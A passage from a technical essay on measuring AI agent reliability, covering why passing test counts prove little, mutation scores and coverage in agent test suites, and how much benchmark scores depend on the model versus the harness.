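With n = 413, the formula gives 0.72%. If STEM Agent's 413 passing tests were independent requests from its operational profile, they would support the claim that it fails on fewer than one request in 138. Shen and Shen don't make this claim, and it would be wrong for reasons that apply to almost any suite developers write.

Developers choose their tests instead of drawing them from users' requests. A suite may have five tests for expired passwords and one for an ordinary order, and some tests, such as those of a date parser, don't correspond to a user's request. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) state in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that any prediction from testing requires test cases that are statistically representative of the inputs in actual use. The developers' choice could bias the result in either direction.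 They deliberately test odd inputs, which makes a suite harsher than normal use, but they miss the odd inputs they didn't think of.

A released suite also passes because developers changed the code, or sometimes the tests, until it did. A 100% pass rate mostly shows that they finished this process. To use the formula, a tester would have to count only tests run after the last change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

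The tests aren't independent either. Fifty tests might build their orders with the same helper function, which always creates one item and a valid address, and all fifty would miss a bug that takes two items to trigger. STEM Agent's tests are in 37 files. At the extreme, if all the tests in each file passed or failed together, there would be only 37 independent results, and the formula would give 7.8% instead of 0.72%.

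Tests can also share mistaken assumptions with the code, particularly when one developer writes both. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have by chance. If programmers who work separately make mistakes that affect the same inputs, a developer who misreads a specification will probably repeat the misreading in the tests.

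Rerunning a test with a mocked model adds almost nothing, because the code repeats the same calculation. If a team runs 413 tests after each of 100 edits and gets 41,300 passes, the formula would put the failure rate below 0.0073%, even though the passes all come from the same 413 tests. Reruns with a real model do add information, but only about the same tasks. If the agent always fails on 1% of complaints and the retailer runs 100 complaints 30 times each, there is a 37% chance that none of the 3,000 runs includes a complaint it fails on.

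Finally, mocking the model removes a main source of variation. STEM Agent's tests average 7 milliseconds each, which leaves little time for calls to a real model.

To support a claim of 99.9% success, the retailer would need to draw 2,995 complaints at random from its records and have the agent handle every one correctly with a real model. At the earlier estimate of 5 to 36 cents per run, the runs would cost $150 to $1,080. Writing down the correct outcome for each complaint would probably cost more. The result would hold only as long as customers kept complaining about the same things in the same proportions.

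### What a record without failures can show

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The rule of three is compatible with this because it puts an upper limit only on how often bugs cause a failure, not on how many bugs a system contains.

For some systems, testing cannot reach even that limit. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

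Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six bugs found in one program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Those that remain are harder to find, and removing one improves the software less. In their data from a command and control system, the ratio of total testing time to the average time until the next failure rose from 22 after 40 failures to 70 after 130.

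Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer should expect next. Suppose the observer has no prior opinion about the software and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this is one half. The same reasoning applies to requests instead of hours, so even if all 413 tests had been representative requests, this observer would give only even odds that the next 413 would all succeed.

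The developers' record may justify an observer in starting with a higher opinion of a product's reliability. If their last n products all met a reliability target and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. A thorough test suite might also justify a higher starting opinion. But Littlewood and Strigini doubt that evidence about how developers work can justify very strong beliefs, partly because nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

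Safety engineers still use statistical testing despite these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating the most critical systems, while stating that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Most claims about agents involve much lower reliability. A retailer needs 299 runs to show 99% success, so the difficulty of certifying aircraft software doesn't justify leaving an agent unmeasured.

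### Do more tests find more faults?

Developers mostly write tests to find faults, not to estimate a failure rate, so it is fairer to judge a test count by whether suites with more tests find more faults.

Within one project, larger test suites usually detect more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, took the developers' tests for five large Java programs and drew 31,000 random suites from them, each with a fixed size between 3 and 3,000 tests. They planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each suite detected. The correlations between suite size and the number of faults detected ranged from 0.51 to 0.98.

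Test suites with higher coverage usually detected more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero when suite size was held constant. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage is a useful warning, but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

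Adding a test to a suite can't undo a detection, so larger samples from the same pool will detect at least as much on average. This result is close to a certainty, and it doesn't help a reader compare 413 tests in one project with 595 in another.

Test counts also have no standard unit. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) point out that a developer can merge a whole suite into one test or split it into hundreds without changing what it checks. They cite a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, who found that developers exposing a known bug were as likely to strengthen an existing test, which leaves the count unchanged, as to add a new one.

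### Planted faults as a stand-in for real ones

The mutation score depends on planted faults, which may differ from the mistakes programmers make. Just and colleagues checked this with 357 real faults from five Java programs. Suites that detected more planted faults were more likely to detect the real ones. The correlation was moderate to strong, and stronger than the one for coverage.

In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues challenged this result using 231 of the same faults. They found little or no correlation between detecting planted faults and detecting real ones among random test suites of the same size. They concluded that suite size explained most of the earlier result.

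Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argue that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading. In one example, 23 of a JavaScript compiler's 6,068 tests detect a real fault. A random tenth of the compiler's tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23. Detection therefore varies little between suites of that size, and the correlation can't exceed 0.56 even if the underlying relationship is perfect.

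They also compared mutation score and coverage by shrinking test suites. When they kept enough tests to detect all the same planted faults, most suites could still detect the real fault. When they kept only enough tests to preserve coverage, the suites lost much of that ability. This is good evidence for preferring the mutation score to coverage, at least for tests that people write.

Language models can write tests in any quantity, which makes a count of passing tests harder to interpret. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. The number of tests had almost no correlation with the mutation score (0.03) and a weak one with detecting the real bugs. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*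 (2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between the number of test functions and the mutation score, perhaps because models write more tests for classes that are harder to test.

In the Java study, coverage and mutation scores were useful for comparing models that were given a correct version of the code. When the models were given the buggy version, coverage no longer reliably indicated whether their tests would expose the bug. A model that writes tests from faulty code can easily record the faulty behaviour as the expected result. The mutation score doesn't help in that case, because mutation testing starts from a suite that passes on the buggy code, which excludes any test that exposes the bug.

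### Ten agents and their tests

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage and mutation scores in ten popular open-source agents. It focused mainly on the harness code that depends on the model's output, because that code must handle whatever the model produces.

Xiong and colleagues count a line as model-dependent if it uses a value derived from the model's output, or if such a value determines whether the line runs. In the earlier test of `search_events`, the line that decodes the city from the tool call uses the model's output directly. The line that rejects the call runs only if the model left out the city. Code that loads a password at startup is not model-dependent. To find model-dependent lines, they wrote a program that starts at every call to a model and follows the result through variables, functions and decisions until it finds no more dependent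 code.

On average, model-dependent code makes up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches. The developers' tests run only 44.27% of these lines on average and detect 33.60% of the faults planted in them.

| Agent | Thousands of lines | Tests | Line coverage of model-dependent code | Mutation score of that code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 166 | 595 | 92.8% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 162 | 549 | 68.1% | 60.9% |
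| OpenClaw | 851 | 2,352 | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | 195 | 2,646 | 54.9% | 41.7% |
| Aider | 20 | 489 | 53.9% | 35.1% |
| Browser Use | 71 | 869 | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| SWE-agent | 13 | 90 | 44.8% | 24.1% |
| PR-Agent | 21 | 478 | 27.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 31 | 47 | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | 45 | 75 | 5.4% | 3.6% |

OpenClaw has about four times as many tests as Kimi Code, but its tests detect only 53.18% of planted faults (the mutation score), compared with 70.94% for Kimi Code. This is partly because OpenClaw has five times as much code to test. Aider and PR-Agent are a better comparison because they are almost the same size and have almost the same number of tests. Aider's suite detects twice the share of planted faults that PR-Agent's does.

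Agents with more tests tend to have higher mutation scores (the rank correlation is about 0.75), and the three agents with fewer than 100 tests all score below 25%. But among the seven with more than 400 tests, the correlation is only about 0.3, and scores range from 17% to 71%. A very low count is therefore a bad sign, but you can't tell from a count of several hundred whether a test suite is strong or weak.

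Xiong and colleagues used different tools to plant faults in Python and TypeScript, so comparisons across the two languages need some care. The three highest scores belong to the three agents written mainly in TypeScript, and some of that lead may come from the difference in tools. This doesn't affect the comparison between OpenClaw and Kimi Code, both written in TypeScript, or the one between Aider and PR-Agent, both written in Python.

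About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that tests ran, but the tests still passed because the faults didn't change anything they checked.

Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decisions in model-dependent code and checked which outcomes the tests covered. The tests covered every outcome for 26% of the decisions, some outcomes for 25%, and none for 50%. Decisions about tool calls had the highest share fully tested, at 38%, which fits the earlier finding that developers concentrate on tools. The share was 18% for decisions about recovering from errors and 14% for those that coordinate the agent's work. Tool calls follow a schema, so a tester can easily write valid and invalid examples, but to test a recovery step, the tester must first create a believable history of failures.

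### Why Kimi Code's tests reach further

All ten agents' suites use many mocks, so mocking alone doesn't explain Kimi Code's high score. Xiong and colleagues read its tests and found reusable tools for creating realistic situations. Some functions build a scripted model reply with all the required fields, such as one that requests a tool or ends the turn. Others play back a valid sequence of replies. The suite also includes small local servers that imitate a model provider, and stand-ins for the environment where the agent's tools run.

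These tools matter because each component requires its input in a certain form. Suppose a developer wants to test what an agent does after its second failed attempt to order a kettle. The test needs two tool calls, two error results with matching identifiers, and a record of both in the agent's memory. If any of these is missing or malformed, the harness may stop before it reaches the code being tested. A function that sets up this history in one line makes it easy to add a third failure, a different error or a missing identifier.

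OpenClaw also has many mocks and prepared inputs, but its developers built them mostly for individual tests. To test a new situation, a developer often has to work out again what each component expects. Xiong and colleagues call these expectations contracts, and argue that Kimi Code's suite does better because its tools have the contracts built in. Their experiment with generated tests is better evidence for this than the comparison of the two suites, which can't establish it because the projects differ in many other ways, including size.

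### Generating tests that respect the contracts

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write tests for model-dependent code. It finds code that existing tests don't reach and prompts the model to write a test that does. The prompt contains general rules about contracts, such as giving a mocked tool call the same structure as a real one. The model can also look up definitions in the agent's source code, for example to learn which fields an action needs. HarnessTester then runs the test, and the model revises it.

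To see whether such tests find real faults, Xiong and colleagues collected 250 bugs that the ten agents' developers had already fixed. They kept only bugs that no test in the project had detected at the time. HarnessTester received the faulty version and the location of the bug, but not the fix or a description. A test counted as detecting the bug if it failed on the faulty version, passed on the fixed one, and the researchers confirmed by hand that it exposed the same bug.

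| Method | Bugs detected, of 250 | False alarms | Cost per detected bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $1.80 |
| HarnessTester without contract support | 15 | 5 | $4.33 |
| Best existing test generators | 2 | 0 | $10.84 |

The middle row supports the explanation for Kimi Code's score, because the same model found almost three times as many bugs when it had help with contracts. Some of the false alarms had the opposite cause. For example, one test left a required field out of a tool call and expected the harness to handle the omission in a way its developers had never promised.

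HarnessTester still missed 207 of the 250 bugs, although it had the location of each one. Its effect also depends on the size of the project. In two hours per agent, its tests raised coverage of model-dependent lines by an average of 26 percentage points. In OpenClaw, where the researchers had planted 46,967 faults, the new tests detected only 185 that earlier tests had missed, which raised the mutation score by 0.39 points.

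Xiong and colleagues then ran HarnessTester on current versions of the agents, choosing 100 functions in each codebase. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers have confirmed 69 of the new bugs, and 64 have a fix or a proposed fix. Even Kimi Code, which had the highest mutation score, had three new bugs and two known ones.

One confirmed bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use is supposed to replace passwords and keys with a placeholder before it saves a history of its actions. The replacement code checked text, dictionaries and lists but skipped lists inside other lists, so if the model chose an action with a key in a nested list in its arguments, Browser Use saved the key in plain text. To find this, the test had to build a valid action, put it in a valid history, save the history and search the file for the key. Neither the best existing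 generator for Python nor HarnessTester without contract support found the bug.

These results show that popular agents contain faults that their own test suites miss, but not how often users run into those faults. A nested list of secrets may be rare in practice. An agent whose tests have a high mutation score could still have a high failure rate if the model often makes poor decisions that the harness carries out perfectly.

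### What to report beside a test count

Authors who publish a test count should also give the size of the code, since 413 tests might be plenty for 5,000 lines but far too few for 500,000. They should state how many of the tests call a real model and which components the other tests mock.

The mutation score is the most useful figure to add to a count of passing tests, ideally with a separate score for the code that depends on the model's output. Coverage is easier to measure and shows where tests are missing, but a figure for the whole project can hide lower coverage of the model-dependent code. SWE-agent's tests, for example, run 59% of all its lines but only 45% of the model-dependent ones. If a language model wrote the tests, whoever reports the count should mention whether the model worked from the code or from a separate description of what the code should do.

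An author who wants to claim a failure rate needs separate runs of a complete agent with a real model. They should state where the tasks came from, how many runs there were, how many failed, and whether they changed the agent after seeing any of the results. If someone fixed the agent partway through, only the runs after the fix count toward the bound on that rate.

An author might report that a framework's 413 tests, all with a mocked model, cover 80% of the model-dependent branches and detect 60% of the faults planted there. The author might add that an agent built with the framework handled 299 requests, drawn at random from one shop's records, without a failure. Those 299 runs would support a failure rate below 1% for that agent in that shop. The 413 tests wouldn't lower that bound, but they could help developers notice when a later edit breaks something.

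## Whether a score difference belongs to the framework

Suppose one team reports that an agent built with framework X resolved 70% of the retailer's complaints, and another reports 50% for an agent built with framework Y. The frameworks don't necessarily account for the 20-point difference. The teams may have used different models or connected their agents to the order database in different ways, and one may have had a lucky run. X may also suit its team's model but work badly with others.

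Most research on this problem compares finished harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, rather than frameworks. A framework can affect a score only through the harness someone builds with it, so its effect is part of the harness's effect.

### Splitting a score into parts

To separate these influences, an evaluator has to run every model in every harness more than once. In this invented example, models A and B each handle the same 100 complaints twice in harness X and twice in harness Y. Each number is the percentage of complaints resolved in one run.

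| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68, 72 | 72, 76 |
| Model B | 60, 64 | 48, 52 |

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, write each such score as a sum:

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the overall mean, 64. The model effect α is the model's mean minus μ. A averages 72 and B averages 56, so their effects are +8 and −8. The harness effect β is calculated the same way. X averages 66 and Y averages 62, so their effects are +2 and −2. The interaction γ measures how well a particular model and harness suit each other. Based on the model and harness effects alone, A in X should score 64 + 8 + 2 = 74, but it averages 70, so its interaction is −4. The last term, ε, is the difference between a single run's score and the mean for that pair, here always 2 points.

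Squaring each effect and adding up the squares over all eight runs shows how much of the variation comes from each source:

| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 × 8² = 512 | 73% |
| Harness | 8 × 2² = 32 | 4.5% |
| Interaction | 8 × 4² = 128 | 18% |
| Repeated runs | 8 × 2² = 32 | 4.5% |

If the first team used model A and the second used model B, the model accounts for 16 of the 20 points between them and the harness for 4. The 4 points are an average across the two models. X scores 4 points lower than Y with model A but 12 points higher with model B, so a retailer that uses A should choose Y.

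The scores also depend on the tasks. Another 100 complaints would give different scores, and one harness might be better at refunds while the other is better at lost parcels. Using the same complaints for both harnesses ensures that neither gets an easier set, but the result may still not hold for a different mix of complaints.

A benchmark that fixes the model, as MAFBench does in most of its experiments, can't show whether a framework's effect depends on the model, and one that runs each combination only once can't separate that dependence from chance.

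### Evidence that the harness matters more than the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the model does when the models are about equally capable. They cite public leaderboard results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 bug-fixing tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them in SWE-agent, a harness for programming, and 34% in HAL Generalist, a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. A drop of 34 points is 17 tasks, which is too many to be explained by chance.

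Public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal harness kept the whole history in the prompt and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarised old steps and retried. The full one also checked the agent's work after each step and could return to an earlier state. These are the average scores over two runs:

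| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Scores changed by 8.5 to 13 points when the same model ran in a different harness, and by 2.5 to 5 points when a different model ran in the same harness. When the formula is applied to the individual runs, the harness accounts for 87% of the variation, the interaction between harness and model for 9%, the model for 3% and repeated runs for 1%.

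These shares depend heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. They picked three models within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard, and designed three harnesses to be different. By their measure, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Without the minimal harness, the ratio drops to about 3.3, which still supports their argument. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere, and they restrict the argument to models of similar ability.

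They also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data and writing a report on it. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. Six of the seven harnesses were the best for at least one model.

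The results support a weaker claim about the harness than the score gaps suggest. The formula attributes about 51% of the variation in the published averages to the model and 11% to the harness. The other 38% is chance and the interaction between model and harness, which Yao and colleagues can't separate because they ran each combination once. Most of that 38% comes from Qwen3.8-27B. Without it, the model accounts for about 71%, the harness for 11%, and interaction and chance for 17%.

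One weak harness, Nanobot, also accounts for much of the remaining score difference. It had the lowest score with six of the ten models, and without it the gaps for the three GPT-5.6 models shrink to about 3 points. As in the earlier comparisons of frameworks, identifying a harness that works badly is easier than ranking the others.

### Evidence that the model matters more

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared eight models on 54 benchmarks, with three runs per task. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 45.1 points, 5.2 times the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst harnesses.

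This ratio also depends on the choice of models, which ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Every model ran in a shared harness called Terminus-2 and in its own maker's harness, so no GPT model ran in Claude Code and no Claude model ran in Codex. The results therefore can't show whether a company's harness would help another company's models. The 8.7 points would still matter to someone who has already chosen a model.

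*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information. Scores depended much less on the harness than on the model. Each harness raised or lowered the average score across nine models by no more than 0.7 points, while the models' own averages spanned 27.2 points. Three identical runs of one agent differed by up to 0.4 points, so most of the harness effects were barely larger than chance variation.

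In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) mainly examined how score differences between frameworks compare with chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they counted how many passed in one run and failed in the other.

| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
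|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

A harness that won a task in the first round didn't reliably win it again in the second, either. For two of the models, Liu and Han looked at the tasks on which a pair of harnesses got different results from each other in both rounds. The same harness won both times on 5 of these tasks, and the winner changed on 7.

The table alone doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good. If 13 tasks in 100 change outcome, the pass rates may differ by 1 point (7 improve and 6 get worse) or by 9 points (11 improve and 2 get worse). Liu and Han therefore estimated the differences in pass rate on 445 other tasks. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For individual models, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

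They did find real effects in particular combinations of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set. OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue a response that reaches the length limit. This ended 34 of its attempts, and all but one failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

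A single run can be misleading even with 445 tasks. In Liu and Han's first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which the scores of unchanged agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points over ten reruns on SWE-bench Verified. The earlier three-by-three experiment looks unusually stable by comparison, since its paired runs never differed by more than a point even though it had only 100 tasks.

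The harness had a clearer effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be chance. Part of the extra cost comes from the 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions that Claude Code sends with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses because it took more steps.

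All three harnesses are established programming products. Two agents that a retailer's developers built in a month might differ from each other much more than these three do.

### One harness at 19% and 73%

Some harness comparisons partly measure how well someone connected each harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that scored 19.1% on a set of bug-fixing tasks with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Both conditions used the same model, GLM 5.1. The figures come from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), whose current version reports 19.3% and 71.2%, averaged over three runs.

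The benchmark's grader needs a patch that it can apply to the project, but OpenClaw is a general assistant that edits files and may describe the result in prose. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of patches failed to apply, so those tasks failed whether or not the agent had found the bug. The full adapter ignores the agent's final message and creates the patch by comparing the edited project with the original. With this adapter, fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply.

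The 52-point difference is due to neither the model nor the harness. Some of the lowest scores in the earlier comparison of seven frameworks may have a similar cause, because the frameworks that received them had no tool for writing patches.

Zheng and colleagues gave seven harnesses full adapters, and the harnesses then scored between 62.9% and 73.1% with GLM 5.1. With Qwen 3.6-flash, Hermes Agent scored 62.8% and GenericAgent 38.5%. So good adapters reduce the score differences between harnesses, but large differences can remain, particularly with some models.

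*MedicalHarness* found that the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points on calculation and patient-history tasks. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A harness that stops too early can therefore lower a model's score without making the model worse at medicine.

### Four harnesses on 15 tasks

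τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, comes with four harnesses of its own. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in each of them on the same 15 retail tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in the harness that uses ordinary tool calls and 0.400 in one called ReAct, a swing of 0.267, or four tasks. They also repeated one combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ordinary tool calls. Its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 with nothing changed, a difference of 0.133, or two tasks.

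It isn't fair to compare the harness effect directly with the noise, which is about half as large. The 0.267 is the gap between the best and worst of four harnesses, for the model with the largest gap. Even with a single harness, the gap between the best and worst of four runs would average about 1.8 times the gap between two, if scores are roughly normally distributed. If the one rerun was typical, the best and worst of four identical harnesses would therefore be about 0.24 apart on average. For seven runs, as in *Harness-Bench*, the factor is 2.4 instead of 1.8.

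A task-by-task comparison is also inconclusive. GPT-4o did better with ordinary tool calls on six tasks and worse on two. If a coin toss decided each of the eight, a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time.

There is still some sign of a real effect, since ReAct had the lowest score with all three models. Across the three models, the best harness beat ReAct on 15 task attempts and lost on 5. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time if the 20 results were independent, but they aren't fully independent because the models attempted the same 15 tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues sensibly present the numbers as estimates, not as proof of a difference.

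### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about how much the harness matters comes from which models and harnesses are tested. Testing similar models in very different harnesses makes the harness look important, while testing a wide range of models in good harnesses makes it look less important.

*MedicalHarness* shows that whether the model or the harness matters more can depend on which models are compared. The researchers ran five models in five harnesses three times each on 107 tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the variance between harnesses was 0.64 times the variance between models. When the researchers left out two models and used only their three main ones, the ratio rose to 1.45.

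The results in *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, fit the same explanation. Moving the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy harness to DSH raised its score by 11.0 points, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 15.4. Replacing the weaker HY4 Flash with HY4 in CodeBuddy raised the score by only 5.1 points. But HY4 Flash and HY4 are versions of the same model, and the score gap would probably be larger between HY4 and a much older model.

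The harness therefore matters to a retailer choosing between two leading models. If the retailer is considering a much smaller model to save money, the choice of model will probably matter more.

The interaction is the other source of disagreement. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SciWorkBench*, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 scientific tasks:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
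|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

The average difference is −0.1 points, so a study that reported only averages would find that the harness made no difference. But the choice of harness changed the scores of GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash by about 15 points each, in opposite directions.

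Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. With very many tasks, their measure approaches

ρ = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(interaction))

where σ² is the variance from each source. The harness's own effect doesn't appear, because a harness that adds 5 points to every model leaves their order unchanged. A value near 1 means that the harnesses produce almost the same ranking, and a value near 0 means that a ranking in one harness says little about the ranking in another.

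They applied the measure to nine benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents use websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce scientific results. Studies using different benchmarks could therefore reach different but correct conclusions about how much the harness changes the ranking of models. The estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

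Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of tasks would raise the reliability of Online-Mind2Web's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. To learn which model is better in general, evaluators would have to test the models in more harnesses.

Someone choosing a framework needs to know how well the ranking of harnesses holds across different models. The same formula applies, with the harness's variance in place of the model's. In the invented grid, the variances are 64 for the model, 4 for the harness and 16 for the interaction. Agreement between the two harnesses' results on how models compare is 64/80, or 0.8, but agreement between the two models' results on how harnesses compare is only 4/20, or 0.2. The average shares in *MedicalHarness* give roughly 0.83 for models and 0.5 for harnesses. A leaderboard can be a worse guide to harnesses than to models because the harnesses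 differ less.

### How to compare frameworks fairly

If the retailer is choosing among three frameworks and might use either of two models, it should test both models in all three. If one framework wins with both models, there is some reason to expect that framework to remain a good choice after the next model update. If the winner depends on the model, the retailer should choose the framework and model together. In *Harness-Bench*, picking the best harness for each model raised the share of new tasks completed in full by about 2.5 percentage points over using one harness for all models, but hardly changed the average score.

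The retailer also has to decide what the agents should have in common. If developers give each agent the same prompts and tools, the comparison better isolates the framework's effect. If they build the best agent they can in each framework, the comparison is closer to how the retailer would use the frameworks, but the scores also depend on the developers' skill.

One agent per framework is a small sample. *MedicalHarness* reports results from a test harness built in LangGraph, with individual features switched off. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a tight limit on the length of each request, the harness completed 44% of tasks on hospital websites when it summarised old history and about 5% when it didn't. If two LangGraph agents can differ by about 39 points, a smaller gap between single agents from two frameworks may come from their settings.

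All the agents need the same budget, but a limit on steps may not ensure this. Liu and Han's step limit covered only a harness's main conversation, so calls by sub-agents didn't count towards it. A spending limit is easier to apply equally. The retailer should also equalise time limits and network access, and publish the cost beside the score. If a limit forces a framework to run in a way its users normally wouldn't run it, a second test with the default settings is worthwhile.

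Every agent should handle the same complaints, several times each. How many complaints the retailer needs depends on how often outcomes change between identical runs. If f is the share of complaints whose outcome changes, n the number of complaints and r the number of runs per agent, the smallest difference that a test will usually detect is roughly

2.8 × √(f / (n × r))

The square root is the typical difference between two agents due to chance. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives the smallest real difference that a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting. With f at 13%, one run on 445 tasks can detect a difference of about 5 points, which matches Liu and Han's estimate. One run on 100 complaints can detect about 10 points, and three runs about 6. To detect 3 points with three runs, the retailer would need about 380 complaints.

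The formula assumes that no framework is consistently better at particular kinds of complaint, and it doesn't work for very small samples. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, two runs had different outcomes on about six. Even if the same harness had succeeded on all six, the difference would only just have been statistically significant.

Testing three frameworks with two models on 100 complaints, three times each, takes 1,800 runs. At the earlier estimate of 5 to 36 cents per run, that would cost between $90 and about $650. The retailer should then test the winner on new complaints, because the highest of several scores is usually partly luck.

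Anyone who publishes such a comparison should also publish the adapters and report how many runs ended without a result the grader could use. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "valid completion rate", the share of runs that end normally and deliver something the grader can assess, right or wrong. The study used a design close to the one described here, running several models in four harnesses, including LangChain's DeepAgents, with a common adapter and matched limits. It found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark.

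*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes publishing a "harness card" with each score, listing details such as the tools, step limits, retry rules and how old history is handled. By comparing two cards, a reader could see that framework X's agent retried failed database calls and framework Y's didn't. The retailer could then turn on retries in Y and run the complaints again before deciding whether to switch.

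## Whether a benchmark score measures task completion

The retailer can compare frameworks X and Y fairly and still choose the wrong one if its grader often marks results incorrectly. For example, the grader can fail an agent for sending a replacement kettle, a valid solution, when the answer key allows only a refund. It can also pass an agent that refunds the wrong amount if it checks that the customer received a refund without checking the amount.

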